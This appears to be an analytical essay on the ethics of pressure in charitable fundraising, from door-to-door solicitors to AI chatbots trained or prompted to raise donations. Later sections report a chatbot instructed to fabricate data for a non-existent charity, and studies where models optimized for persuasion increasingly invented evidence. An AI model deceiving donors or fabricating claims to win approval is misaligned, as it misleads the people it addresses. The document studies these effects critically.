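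Other assumptions about how much people care about the hospital put the average loss between 70 cents and $1.33, and the break-even point between $2.90 and $5.50. The amount raised makes a bigger difference. Households actually gave about $1.16 on average, more than the model predicts, partly because it predicts too few gifts above $20. Using that figure, the hospital kept 69 cents per household, and each dollar it kept had to do only $1.60 worth of good to break even. The people who made the large gifts were probably glad to give, so the true loss may also be below $1.10. But a few large gifts can change an average a lot, and another round of visits might not bring them in.

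The unfamiliar charity from another state collected 33 cents per household, which didn't cover the solicitor's wages. The charity lost 14 cents per visit, and each visit cost households 44 cents. Unless some of the new donors gave again later, the visits left the charity with less money, however much good it could do with each dollar.

A single visit does seem to do each person little harm, since refusing the hospital was about as bad as losing $3.75. But many charities send solicitors. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that, if these visits were typical, door-to-door fundraising does the people it reaches harm equivalent to losing hundreds of millions of dollars in total. Other techniques can cost one person a lot of money, as when the pre-ticked weekly box left the businessman with $20,000 in charges.

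### New money or another charity's money

The calculation so far assumes that none of the hospital's money would have gone to another charity. Suppose instead that some of it would have, and that the other charity does just as much good with a dollar:

| Share of gifts taken from other charities | Good each dollar must do to break even |
|---|---|
| None | $4.50 |
| 10% | $6.40 |
| 20% | $11 |
| 30% | $39 |
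| 34% or more | No amount is enough |

Displacement matters this much because two-thirds of what the solicitors collect goes to wages. If other charities lose more than the remaining third, the visits reduce the total available for good causes.

Major public appeals seem to bring in new money. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, studied 4.5 million donations that 107,559 people in Britain made through special charity accounts to more than 80,000 charities over five years. In that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for 13 aid charities, launched six national appeals. Gifts to the committee and its members jumped after each launch and returned to normal after about ten weeks. Gifts to all other charities also rose in the first five weeks, which on its own would suggest that the appeals helped them too, but then fell below their usual level.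 Over 20 weeks the rise and fall cancelled out, so the other charities got some of their money sooner but no less of it.

These donors were unusually generous: just over half were among the top tenth of donors in Britain. The money in their accounts can only go to charity, so some of the extra gifts may have come from balances they would eventually have given away. A disaster also creates a new need, whereas a solicitor may collect for the same hospital every year.

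Meer (2017), in *Does fundraising create new giving?*, found no sign of displacement on DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask for classroom supplies. Matching grants attracted money to some requests without reducing gifts to similar ones, either at the time or later. But the data come from one website, so they would not show whether a donor gave less to her church.

A large experiment in Germany is less reassuring. In November 2017, Save the Children showed fundraising videos on Facebook for two weeks in about two-thirds of 7,686 postcode areas, chosen at random. Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, counted donations to the charity from each area until the end of the year, whether or not anyone had clicked on a video. The areas with videos gave €17.65 more per million inhabitants per day, an increase of about 14%, though the increase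 was clearer in the number of gifts than in the amount of money. Each euro spent on the campaign brought in €1.45 by the end of the year.

Over the same period, online donations to 23 similar charities fell by €25 or €59 per million inhabitants per day, depending on the method. Both figures are larger than Save the Children's gain, but they are so imprecise that the true loss could be zero. Areas with and without videos had also differed in their giving to these charities before the campaign began. On the donation website betterplace.org, donations to children's projects fell relative to other projects while the videos were running, though the difference was no longer clear by the end of the year.

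Adena and Hager suggest that the videos may have taken advertising space that other charities would have filled. If so, donors may have responded to whichever appeal they saw, without having a fixed budget for charity.

These studies suggest that an emergency appeal is more likely to raise new money than a routine appeal that competes with similar ones. But none of them involved a solicitor at the door. Someone who gives $5 to end a conversation may not count it as part of her giving for the year, so she may have no reason to give less elsewhere. A charity that uses the good done for recipients to justify pressure still needs evidence of this, because the justification could fail if even a third of its gifts came at the expense of other charities.

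### The donation button on the bottle machine

A request can also have bad effects that don't appear in donation records. Swedes pay a deposit on drinks cans and bottles, and get it back by feeding the empties into a machine at a grocery store. In 2006, one of the country's largest grocery chains began installing machines with a second button, which donated the refund to projects in poor countries.

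In *Do people avoid opportunities to donate?*, Knutsson, Martinsson and Wollbrant (2012) compared refunds at more than 180 stores with those in the same month a year earlier. In the month a new machine arrived, a store's refunds fell by about 5,200 kronor relative to the month before. Six months later they were down by 12,300 kronor. Most of the fall was in cans, which carried a deposit of half a krona, so the average store was taking in roughly 20,000 fewer cans a month.

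Nobody asked these customers for anything in person, and they could get their money by pressing the other button. Knutsson and colleagues conclude that people were avoiding the opportunity to give. But the stores didn't get the new machines at random. They usually replaced an old one when it broke or was no longer worth maintaining, and refunds may already have been falling slowly in the months before. This earlier decline was too small to explain the sudden drop when the machine arrived, but could explain some of the later decline. Customers may also have disliked something else about the new machines, although the researchers say their main features were the same.

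If customers took their cans to another shop, they lost some time and the first shop may have lost some sales. If they threw the cans away, the button also reduced recycling. The study can't show which they did, but either way, counting only the money donated through the button would miss these losses.

### Whether a gentler request would do as well

In Chicago, the flyer with a "do not disturb" box was a gentler alternative to an unannounced visit. It added the cost of delivering flyers but saved solicitors time, because they could skip households that had ticked the box. Whether it would have served the hospital just as well depends on whether we use the gifts that the model predicts or those that households actually made:

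| Per household, for the hospital | Unannounced visit | Flyer with tick-box |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss to households | $1.10 | $0.56 |
| Money left after costs, using predicted gifts | $0.24 | $0.29 |
| Money left after costs, using actual gifts | $0.69 | $0.19 |

If we use the model's predicted gifts, the hospital can't justify pressure, because the opt-out flyer leaves it with more money and halves the loss to households. DellaVigna and colleagues therefore call the opt-out a possible "win-win solution". If we use the actual gifts, the unannounced visit raises 50 cents more than the flyer but leaves households 54 cents worse off, so the extra money makes up for the harm if each dollar does at least about $1.10 worth of good. The fall in actual gifts with the opt-out could be due to chance, but the model fits the opt-out results poorly, so we don't know which comparison is closer to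 the truth.

Other experiments suggest that charities can sometimes be gentler without losing much money. The students whom Späth allowed to avoid further requests gave no less than the others, and in Munich, simply announcing a large gift raised as much as the matching offers. These results suggest that a charity should test a gentler request before claiming that it has to use pressure, though they don't show that a gentler request always works as well.

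### A highly effective charity

Suppose a charity passes on 90 cents of each dollar it receives to families living on $1,000 a year. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. It would then be worth 100 times as much to these families as to the Chicago households, whose incomes were around $100,000. Each dollar the charity receives would do about $90 worth of good, 20 times what the hospital needed to break even.

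Where the money would otherwise have gone now matters in a different way. If each dollar does *B* dollars' worth of good at the charity that is collecting and *b* at the charity that loses out, the net good per household is

0.244 × *B* − *D* × *b* − 1.10

where *D* is the amount displaced. This uses the model's figures for the hospital.

| Good per dollar at the charity collecting | Gifts displaced | Net good per household |
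|---|---|---|
| $90 | All 72 cents, from a charity that does $5 | +$17 |
| $90 | 7 cents, from a charity that also does $90 | +$14 |
| $5 | None | +$0.10 |
| $5 | 7 cents, from a charity that does $90 | −$6 |

The effective charity would still do a lot of good even if every cent it raised would otherwise have gone to ordinary charities. An ordinary charity that just breaks even does harm if a tenth of what it collects would otherwise have gone to the effective one. So the argument from benefits doesn't excuse pressure by charities in general, and most of them can't know what their donors would otherwise have supported.

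An effective charity that works abroad may also raise less at the door than a well-liked local hospital. If it did only as well as the unfamiliar charity in Chicago, its solicitors would bring in less than $7 an hour. A volunteer would help it more by working for an hour at a solicitor's wage and donating her pay.

Whether such a charity can justify pressure depends largely on whether a gentler request would raise as much. If the actual gifts in Chicago are the better guide, switching to the tick-box would spare each household a loss worth 54 cents but give up about $45 worth of good. If the predicted gifts are the better guide, switching would spare people the pressure and also do more good.

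### When the benefits are large enough

The same reasoning would excuse much worse conduct. If raising another 50 cents per household does $45 worth of good, a solicitor could justify making up a story about a dying child. Stealing $5 from each household and giving it to the effective charity would do even more good, because none of the money would go to wages.

Most of us would say the pickpocket wrongs his victims however well he spends their money. Some would say the same of a solicitor who manipulates donors. On this view, the main thing she takes from a donor is the right to decide what to do with her own money, not $5 or a few minutes of comfort, and a benefit to someone else doesn't restore that right. The households that refused have a simpler complaint, because they bore the net loss from the hospital's visits without having agreed to help anyone.

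The rule that the good done for recipients can never excuse pressure is hard to accept, at least for mild pressure. If a child collapsed in the street and a bystander shamed a reluctant driver into taking her to hospital, it would be strange to say that the bystander should have let the driver leave because embarrassing him was wrong.

A position between these two is more plausible. The bystander was right to shame the driver, and he also manipulated him. The child's survival is a reason to shame the driver, but it doesn't change the fact that he agreed mainly to escape embarrassment. Similarly, a doorstep visit that fails the refusal test still fails it even if the charity spends the money well. The benefits to recipients are relevant to whether the charity may make the visit anyway.

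If a good enough result only outweighs the wrong of manipulating donors, the charity still has reason to look for a gentler method, to tell donors afterwards how it influenced them, and to return the money to those who object. It would owe them nothing if the result meant that nobody had been manipulated. A solicitor, or an AI system that steers gifts toward effective charities, should also be less confident than the bystander, who could see the child, because both rely on estimates of how much good the money will do, and those estimates may be wrong.

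The bystander had no time to try anything else, but a charity that visits the same streets every year can send a flyer with a tick-box to half of them and compare how much it raises from each half.

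## AI fundraisers: what the trials measured

According to the Chicago model's figures, about two-thirds of what the hospital's solicitors collected went to paying them. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, each at very little cost, so a charity that used one instead could keep nearly all of each gift. Researchers have begun testing such systems on real people. Some systems wrote short appeals and others talked with potential donors. The money at stake was mostly small sums that the researchers had supplied.

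The AI trials grew out of research on conversations between people. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang et al., 2019) collected 1,017 online chats in which one paid worker tried to persuade another to give part of her earnings to Save the Children. Wang and colleagues labeled the persuasion strategies in 252 of the chats. Of ten strategies, only providing information about the donation was significantly linked to donating. That could easily be luck, since testing ten useless strategies has roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

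*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label all 1,017 chats. The choice of strategy predicted little about who gave, though people gave less in chats that used guilt. The workers chose their own strategies and may have tried guilt on people who were already saying no, so this doesn't prove that guilt reduces giving. Researchers have to assign strategies at random to find out what effect they have.

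### Eight ways to ask

For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments. Participants chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. They could then sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, using their own name and email address. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

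In the first experiment, which used five models, the persuasive chats raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could give some of it to the organization behind the petition. The chats raised the average gift by 8 pence. This increase was small, but the AI's task was to get signatures, so any extra donations were a by-product.

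The second experiment, in March 2026, used four models to compare eight strategies among 9,950 people. On average, the chats raised the share of people who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points and the share who donated 25 pence to the petition's organization by 6.1 points.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | 23.7 |
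| Planning | Help the person decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Step-by-step commitment | Get her to agree to a value, then an intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity | Describe her as someone who acts on her values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have her imagine how she would feel if she did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
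| Information about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

Of the eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue changed people's opinions of the petition the most but was the least effective at getting them to sign it. Overall, a strategy's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on signing. One likely reason is that opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. Existing supporters probably didn't need more facts, but they may have needed a prompt to act.

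The AI mostly got people to act on views they held before the chat, which counts somewhat in its favor on the reasons test. Helping someone plan is useful only if she wants to act, but step-by-step commitment makes it harder for her to back out, as agreeing first may have done for Klinowski's students. Anticipated regret is also meant to make refusing feel worse. A campaign that dropped commitment and regret and relied on facts about the issue would have kept about two-thirds of the gain from the combined strategy.

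The people who signed also agreed to receive emails from the organization, which exposed them to more requests. The number who later unsubscribed would be a useful sign of regret. The paper reports no such follow-up, although the researchers could have contacted participants again through Prolific, the platform used to recruit them.

### A chatbot against professional canvassers

Donations were the main outcome in a later trial by several of the same researchers. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. People recruited online chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, typically for ten minutes, while a control group chatted with an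 AI about a neutral topic. The 2,888 participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established. The headline claim that it was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the lead stayed the same, the AI would be about eleven times as effective as the canvassers at the low end of that range and about twice as effective at the high end.

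The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, not three times as high. Much of the AI's advantage came from people giving a larger part of their £1 bonus. It might not do as well with larger sums. AppcoUK's real donors to Save the Children gave about £36.50 each, and persuading people to give that much of their own money is a different task from persuading them to give up a bonus.

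The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium. On a doorstep, people can see and hear them and have to end the conversation themselves. In the trial, the canvassers typed to strangers who could leave after two exchanges and who chose their donation after the chat ended. The trial is strong evidence that the AI is better than the canvassers at persuading people in writing, but it doesn't show how persuasive either would be on a doorstep.

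The weakness of the comparison is an advantage for the refusal test. There was so little pressure to give that awkwardness about saying no is unlikely to be why most donors gave.

### Two kinds of information

The two studies seem to give conflicting results on how well information persuades people. Facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures, yet the AI that beat the canvassers was told to rely on information.

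Part of the answer is that it used a different kind of information. It was instructed to explain how individual donations turn into results, which was a separate strategy in the petition experiment. Someone deciding what to do with £1 has more use for knowing what it can do than for another statistic about child poverty. But information about impact did not stand out in the petition experiment either, where it ranked below planning and step-by-step commitment.

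The canvasser trial can't show that information produced the donations, because the researchers gave the AI only one strategy. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The gaps were largest for helping participants plan and getting them to commit step by step, followed by giving information about impact. The AI may have gone beyond its instructions. Participants who felt convinced may also have rated it highly on everything.

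The same paper's experiments on political opinions provide better evidence that the AI persuades through information. In those experiments, the AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. It wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Nobody has tested these limits with donations. In Hornsey's review, experiments that changed how effective a gift appeared hardly changed giving, so it would be surprising if facts alone explained a gain of 21 pence.

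Knowing which feature of the chat raised the money would make the reasons test easier to apply. A donor has weighed something relevant if she gives because she has learned what her £1 will do, but not if she gives because the AI listed 37 claims and she assumes that such a long list means a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the political chats, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong. If donors are no better at spotting errors, a charity can't rely on complaints to find out whether its chatbot's claims are accurate and would have to check the transcripts.

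A simple way to separate these explanations is to have the same AI ask for the same donation in four ways, with or without facts about impact, and at either its own speed or a human's.

### Short posts written for particular readers

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested written appeals instead of conversations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six social media posts for six cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 had written half the posts. Students and graduates trained in behavioral science wrote the other half in the first experiment, and ordinary Americans competing for a $10 prize wrote it in the second. Nobody told the participants who had written each post.

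| | Share of the bonus given to each AI-written post | Share given to each human-written post |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Second experiment | 13.3% | 10.5% |

The AI's advantage was less than a third of a cent per post. Even that may overstate what a charity would gain, because the six posts competed on one page for the same 10 cents. An AI-written post could raise more by drawing donations away from the post below it. If every charity used the same model, much of the advantage might disappear.

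Some posts were written to suit the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. Others suited someone very different. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, secular, liberal woman. Caffier and colleagues call these mismatched posts false personalization, though they needn't contain anything false. In the first experiment, personalized posts did no better than generic ones, but mismatched posts did worse. In the second, personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. So there is some evidence that matching helps, but only the first experiment found that mismatched posts do worse than generic ones.

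Personalization is hard to judge by the reasons test because it can change what a reader is told or only how it is worded. A charity that tells a religious reader about its work with churches gives her relevant information. But if it describes the same cancer research in religious language to her and in secular language to her neighbor, any extra gift depends on the wording, which neither would offer as a reason for giving. The experiments measured the combined effect of changes in tone, language and content, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from such differences in wording.

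### Moving gifts to a more effective charity

Charity evaluators estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, is one of the most effective charities in the world. In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could persuade people to support the foundation instead of their favorite charity. Participants divided $1 between the two. Some talked with a language model that argued for the foundation, some read a single message written by a model, and the rest had an unrelated conversation.

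The preprint *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* reports results for 1,949 Americans. The conversation increased gifts to the foundation by 45.9% relative to the control group, and the single message increased them by 28.7%. If people in the control group gave 40 cents, for example, the conversation would have brought this to about 58 cents.

The earlier version credits personalization, while the preprint emphasizes evidence. Comparing a conversation with a single message doesn't settle which is right, because a conversation can answer the reader's objections but also usually lasts longer and contains more arguments.

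This is the most defensible of the AI requests under the tests. The AI gave evidence about what a dollar achieves, which the reasons test requires, and it openly argued for one charity over another. Participants couldn't keep the dollar either way, so the AI's charity didn't gain at their personal expense. Their favorite charity did lose money, though, and a donor might later wish she had stayed loyal to it. The conversation also changed people's moral attitudes, which suggests that at least some of them had reconsidered how to give and weren't just humoring the AI.

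The trial can't show whether the AI would raise new money, because it is easier to persuade someone to redirect a dollar she has to give away than to persuade her to give up one she could spend.

### Gloomy chatbots and invented evidence

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, gave a GPT-4o chatbot eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 people in Europe chatted for three minutes with one version, which asked for money for the "Wildlife Protection Foundation", and then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give.

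The pessimistic versions of the chatbot were told to dwell on loss and death and never to mention hope. People who talked to them felt worse afterwards, trusted the chatbot less and thought it less competent, yet tended to give more. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they warn that chatbots could use gloomy language to make people comply.

That conclusion goes further than the results. The eight personalities did not differ significantly in what they raised (*p* = 0.07). The difference between optimistic and pessimistic versions was borderline (*p* = 0.05) and explained only about 1% of the variation in gifts. An advantage for pessimism would also conflict with the study's other findings, since people who felt better, or who thought the chatbot more trustworthy and competent, generally gave more. By the study's estimates, the drop in mood that the pessimistic versions produced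 goes with a gift about €1 smaller. Pessimism may raise money in some other way that outweighs these effects, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

Participants in a separate check also often failed to recognize the chatbots' personalities. Only about a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive chatbot identified it as submissive.

The trial clearly fails the truth test in one respect. The foundation did not exist, and the chatbot's prompt instructed it to "fabricate realistic data/stories". Participants would presumably not have given to the foundation if they had known it was invented. Inventing a charity made sense for an experiment, since people already have opinions about real ones. The trial also shows how little it takes to make a chatbot deceive donors, because the instruction was one line in a longer prompt.

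### Stories told in the first person

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers*, by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues, reports three experiments on whether an AI fundraiser does better telling a story in the first person ("I lost my home") or the third person ("She lost her home"). The experiments had 345, 355 and 663 participants, according to Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*. In the first, people read about a seriously ill girl and could give away some of 100 tokens, which the researchers later turned into money. Everyone knew whether the fundraiser was a person or an AI.

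| Fundraiser | Told as "I" | Told as "she" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

Human fundraisers did slightly better than AI fundraisers on average, but the choice of pronoun mattered far more. The pattern depended on how much sympathy people felt, not on how credible they found the fundraiser. In the third experiment, the pattern disappeared when the story was about an anonymous group.

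A change of 25 tokens is remarkably large for the effect of a pronoun. Talhelm's explanation relies partly on the idea that naming a victim and showing her face affects giving, but in much bigger studies this made almost no difference. Each version of the first experiment had fewer than 90 readers. Until another team replicates the result, a charity shouldn't expect anything like this gain.

If the effect is real, it is one of the clearest failures of the reasons test among these trials. The girl is equally ill in both versions, so the pronoun gives nobody a reason to donate 50% more. The first-person version may also mislead readers. Those who know that an AI has no home to lose will take "I" to mean the victim, but they may also assume that she wrote or at least approved the words. The appeal is acceptable if she did, but if the AI composed her testimony from a case file, readers have a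 false impression of whose words they are reading.

### How the requests fare on the six tests

| Request | Truth | Awareness | Refusal | Reasons | Regret | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition chats | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on strategy | Depends on strategy | Not measured | Probably passes |
| Save the Children chats | Unclear | Unclear | Probably passes | Unclear | Not measured | Probably passes |
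| Short posts | Probably passes | Unclear | Passes | Unclear if personalized | Not measured | Probably passes |
| Malaria chats | Passes if the evidence was accurate | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Not measured | Probably passes |
| Wildlife chatbots | Fails | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not measured | Fails |
| First-person stories | Depends on who supplied the words | Unclear | Passes | Fails, if the effect is real | Not measured | Probably passes |

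The interests test barely distinguishes these requests, because the sums were tiny and most of the money was for people in need. The wildlife chatbot fails the test because its charity doesn't exist, so a donor would lose her money without helping any animals.

Awareness is unclear in most rows because no trial included a group that was told about the technique before deciding. In the petition experiments, the AI was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade people. Many must have guessed once the petition appeared, but we don't know whether they would have signed as often if the AI had stated its purpose at the start. In the Save the Children trial, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person.

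Studies have found different effects when people know that AI was involved. Niu and colleagues found that disclosure removed the benefit of a fundraising letter. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) reports that people were less willing to give when they learned that AI rather than a person had designed an appeal, because they suspected manipulation. The effect shrank when the charity explained that using AI kept its overheads down. By contrast, readers in Talhelm's experiments suspected human fundraisers of manipulation more than AI ones, and AI messages designed to pass as human did worse than openly labeled ones. Perhaps people resent AI in an appeal they expected a person to have made, but accept appeals from a fundraiser that was an AI from the start. None of these studies tested that explanation.

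### What happened afterwards

None of the trial reports mentions asking donors whether they stood by their gifts. Genç and colleagues measured trust, but only minutes after the chat. At the end of the first petition experiment, people could reconsider and send the money they had raised to GiveWell instead. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money where it was, but they made this choice in the same session, while the conversation was still fresh.

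About four and a half months after the canvasser trial, in September 2026, the researchers invited its participants to a new survey and gave them another £1 to keep or donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. The AI group gave 1.4 pence more on average than the canvasser group, with a plausible range from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more.

The AI did not make people lastingly more generous, but it doesn't seem to have put them off Save the Children. That is some reassurance for a charity worried about later trust. It is weaker evidence about regret, because anyone who felt badly treated may have ignored the second invitation, and people who never learned that they had been talking to an AI could not object to that.

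In YouGov's *Bots for good?*, 59% of UK adults opposed donation appeals personalized by AI. Chappell and Koshy (2026), in *Donor Perceptions of AI*, surveyed 1,020 American donors in September 2026 and found that 70% were concerned about bots posing as humans on a charity's behalf. People often object in surveys to things they don't mind in practice, so these figures don't show how many donors would regret giving. They are still a good reason to measure regret in trials, for example by telling participants at the end what they had been talking to and offering to return their money.

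### Is it easier to refuse a machine?

People probably find it easier to refuse an AI than a person. The students in Dana's experiment apparently gave up money to leave quietly because they didn't want to disappoint a stranger, and most people believe a chatbot can't be disappointed. If so, a charity that replaced its solicitors with chatbots would put less pressure on people, and might lose the gifts that depended on that pressure.

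*How Human–Chatbot Interaction Impairs Charitable Giving* (2022) is consistent with this. In an analysis of existing data and two experiments with imagined scenarios, people gave less after dealing with a chatbot than after dealing with a person. But the researchers attribute the drop to people thinking less about moral duty and more about weighing consequences. They did not measure how uncomfortable people felt saying no.

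The canvasser trial can't settle the question either, because participants didn't know what they were talking to. Any who took the AI for a person may have felt the same obligation they would feel to one. Participants also found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers, and the warmth of its writing could even have made it harder to refuse.

Dadic and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bern designed a more direct test in *Donations in the digital age*. They planned to have 519 people earn money by counting zeros, then report a donation through a plain form, to a chatbot or to a person in a live chat. Participants would know which they were using. The team predicted that people would donate most when reporting to a person and least when using the form. They also planned to measure participants' concern about how they looked to others, and to record whether and how soon they pressed a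 skip button. The skip data would be useful evidence of avoidance, which none of the other trials measured well. A later conference abstract of the same title, by Hafner, Essl and colleagues, gives the same predictions but no results.

Even if people mind refusing a chatbot much less than refusing a person, as predicted, the total burden could still grow. A chatbot can ask again the next day at almost no cost to the charity, whereas a solicitor has to walk to each house. The wildlife chatbots kept arguing for their charity throughout the three minutes, whatever people said. If refusing a chatbot felt like losing 40 cents, someone who refused ten times a month would be slightly worse off than if the hospital's solicitor had visited once.

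## What optimization does to a request when only donations count

The wildlife chatbot invented evidence because its prompt told it to. A system that learns only from donations could start inventing evidence without being told to, if that raises more money.

Even an ordinary split test can produce a misleading email that the copywriter never set out to write. Suppose a charity wants to improve an email of ten sentences. For each sentence, a copywriter suggests ten versions, one of which happens to be misleading, such as "This is your last chance to help" when the charity plans another appeal next month. The charity tests one sentence at a time and keeps the version that raises the most money. If misleading versions did no better than the rest, they would win one round in ten, and the finished email would contain one on average. If they raised enough extra money to win half the rounds, it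 would contain about five.

When a chatbot is trained on donations, it talks to thousands of people, and the training program scores each conversation by the size of the gift. The program then adjusts the model to make replies like those in high-scoring conversations more likely. If making people feel guilty brings in more money than it loses, the chatbot will do it more often, and the charity may never read enough conversations to notice.

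In both cases the system maximizes donations per person asked. Someone who refuses adds no donation, whether she enjoyed hearing about the charity or felt ashamed for the rest of the evening.

### Three appeals and two objectives

A charity could instead maximize

*V* = *D* − *R* − *L* − *C*

*R* is the money it refunds. *L* is how much less people give later than they would have after a plain request. *C* is the dollar value of the discomfort the request causes, including to people who refuse. All are averages per person asked.

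Suppose the charity tests three appeals, each on 1,000 people. The plain one explains what a donation buys. The high-pressure one adds that the charity will publish a list of donors, so neighbors will see who didn't give. The third is the plain appeal with a pre-ticked box that repeats the gift every month. Of its 50 donors, 20 miss the box, pay $40 three times instead of once, and then cancel. Ten of them get the two extra payments back. (People who want to give monthly can do so in response to any of the appeals, and the figures leave out their repeat gifts.)

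| Total for 1,000 people | Plain | High-pressure | Pre-ticked repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations on the first day | $2,000 | $2,700 | $2,000 |
| Donations after three months | $2,000 | $2,700 | $3,600 |
| Refunds | $0 | −$100 | −$800 |
| Later gifts lost | $0 | −$400 | −$900 |
| Money after a year | $2,000 | $2,200 | $1,900 |
| Discomfort | −$50 | −$1,000 | −$200 |
| Fuller objective | $1,950 | $1,200 | $1,700 |

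If the charity looks only at first-day donations, it will choose the high-pressure appeal. If it waits three months, it will choose the pre-ticked box, because repeat payments arrive before refund requests do. After a year, refunds and lost gifts put the pre-ticked box last, and the high-pressure appeal ranks first again. The charity will choose the plain appeal only if it also counts the discomfort each appeal causes.

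Waiting longer therefore reveals only harm that shows up in payment records. Most people who resented the high-pressure appeal gave nothing, so they had nothing to take back, and many would never have given anyway. The plain appeal scores higher on the assumption that the high-pressure one causes $1 of discomfort per person. If the true figure were below 25 cents, the high-pressure appeal would score higher. The charity would need an experiment like the one in Chicago to estimate the figure, and the model of DanChurchAid's reminders shows that such estimates can be unreliable.

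The fuller objective also wrongly counts $800 in the appeal's favor. That money came from extra payments that ten of the people who missed the box never decided to make and never got back.

It also leaves out the good the charity does. Over the year, the high-pressure appeal raises $200 more than the plain one and causes $950 more in discomfort, so it comes out ahead if each dollar donated does more than $4.75 worth of good. A charity that thinks such pressure is wrong even then would have to rule out the appeal before comparing totals.

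### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win makes it less honest. They had two small language models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. In one variant of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, with these results:

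| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. Some of the increases are small, however. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, with Llama's rate of deception rising from 2.3% to 2.6%. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks the trained and untrained models had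 exactly the same rate.

The extra deception was also too rare to explain most of the gains. After training, Llama's sales pitches won about six more contests in every hundred, but only about three more pitches in every thousand were misleading. Unless the checks missed many misleading pitches, most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps better writing. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. The model therefore became more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers, but the test doesn't show that people rewarded its false claims.

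A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify. A larger model played the juror, and the only substantial reward was for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction. When the juror started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised this probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

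Models invented evidence in nearly every trial after training with this skeptical juror, compared with 73% of trials after training with a neutral one. If donors affect training the way jurors did, a fundraising chatbot may learn to invent the most evidence when it is trained with people who are reluctant to give.

As training went on, the models became worse at identifying their own made-up claims as false, even when the researchers asked them outside the role of prosecutor. They may therefore not have been lying in the ordinary sense, but their claims would still fail the truth test, which doesn't depend on intent.

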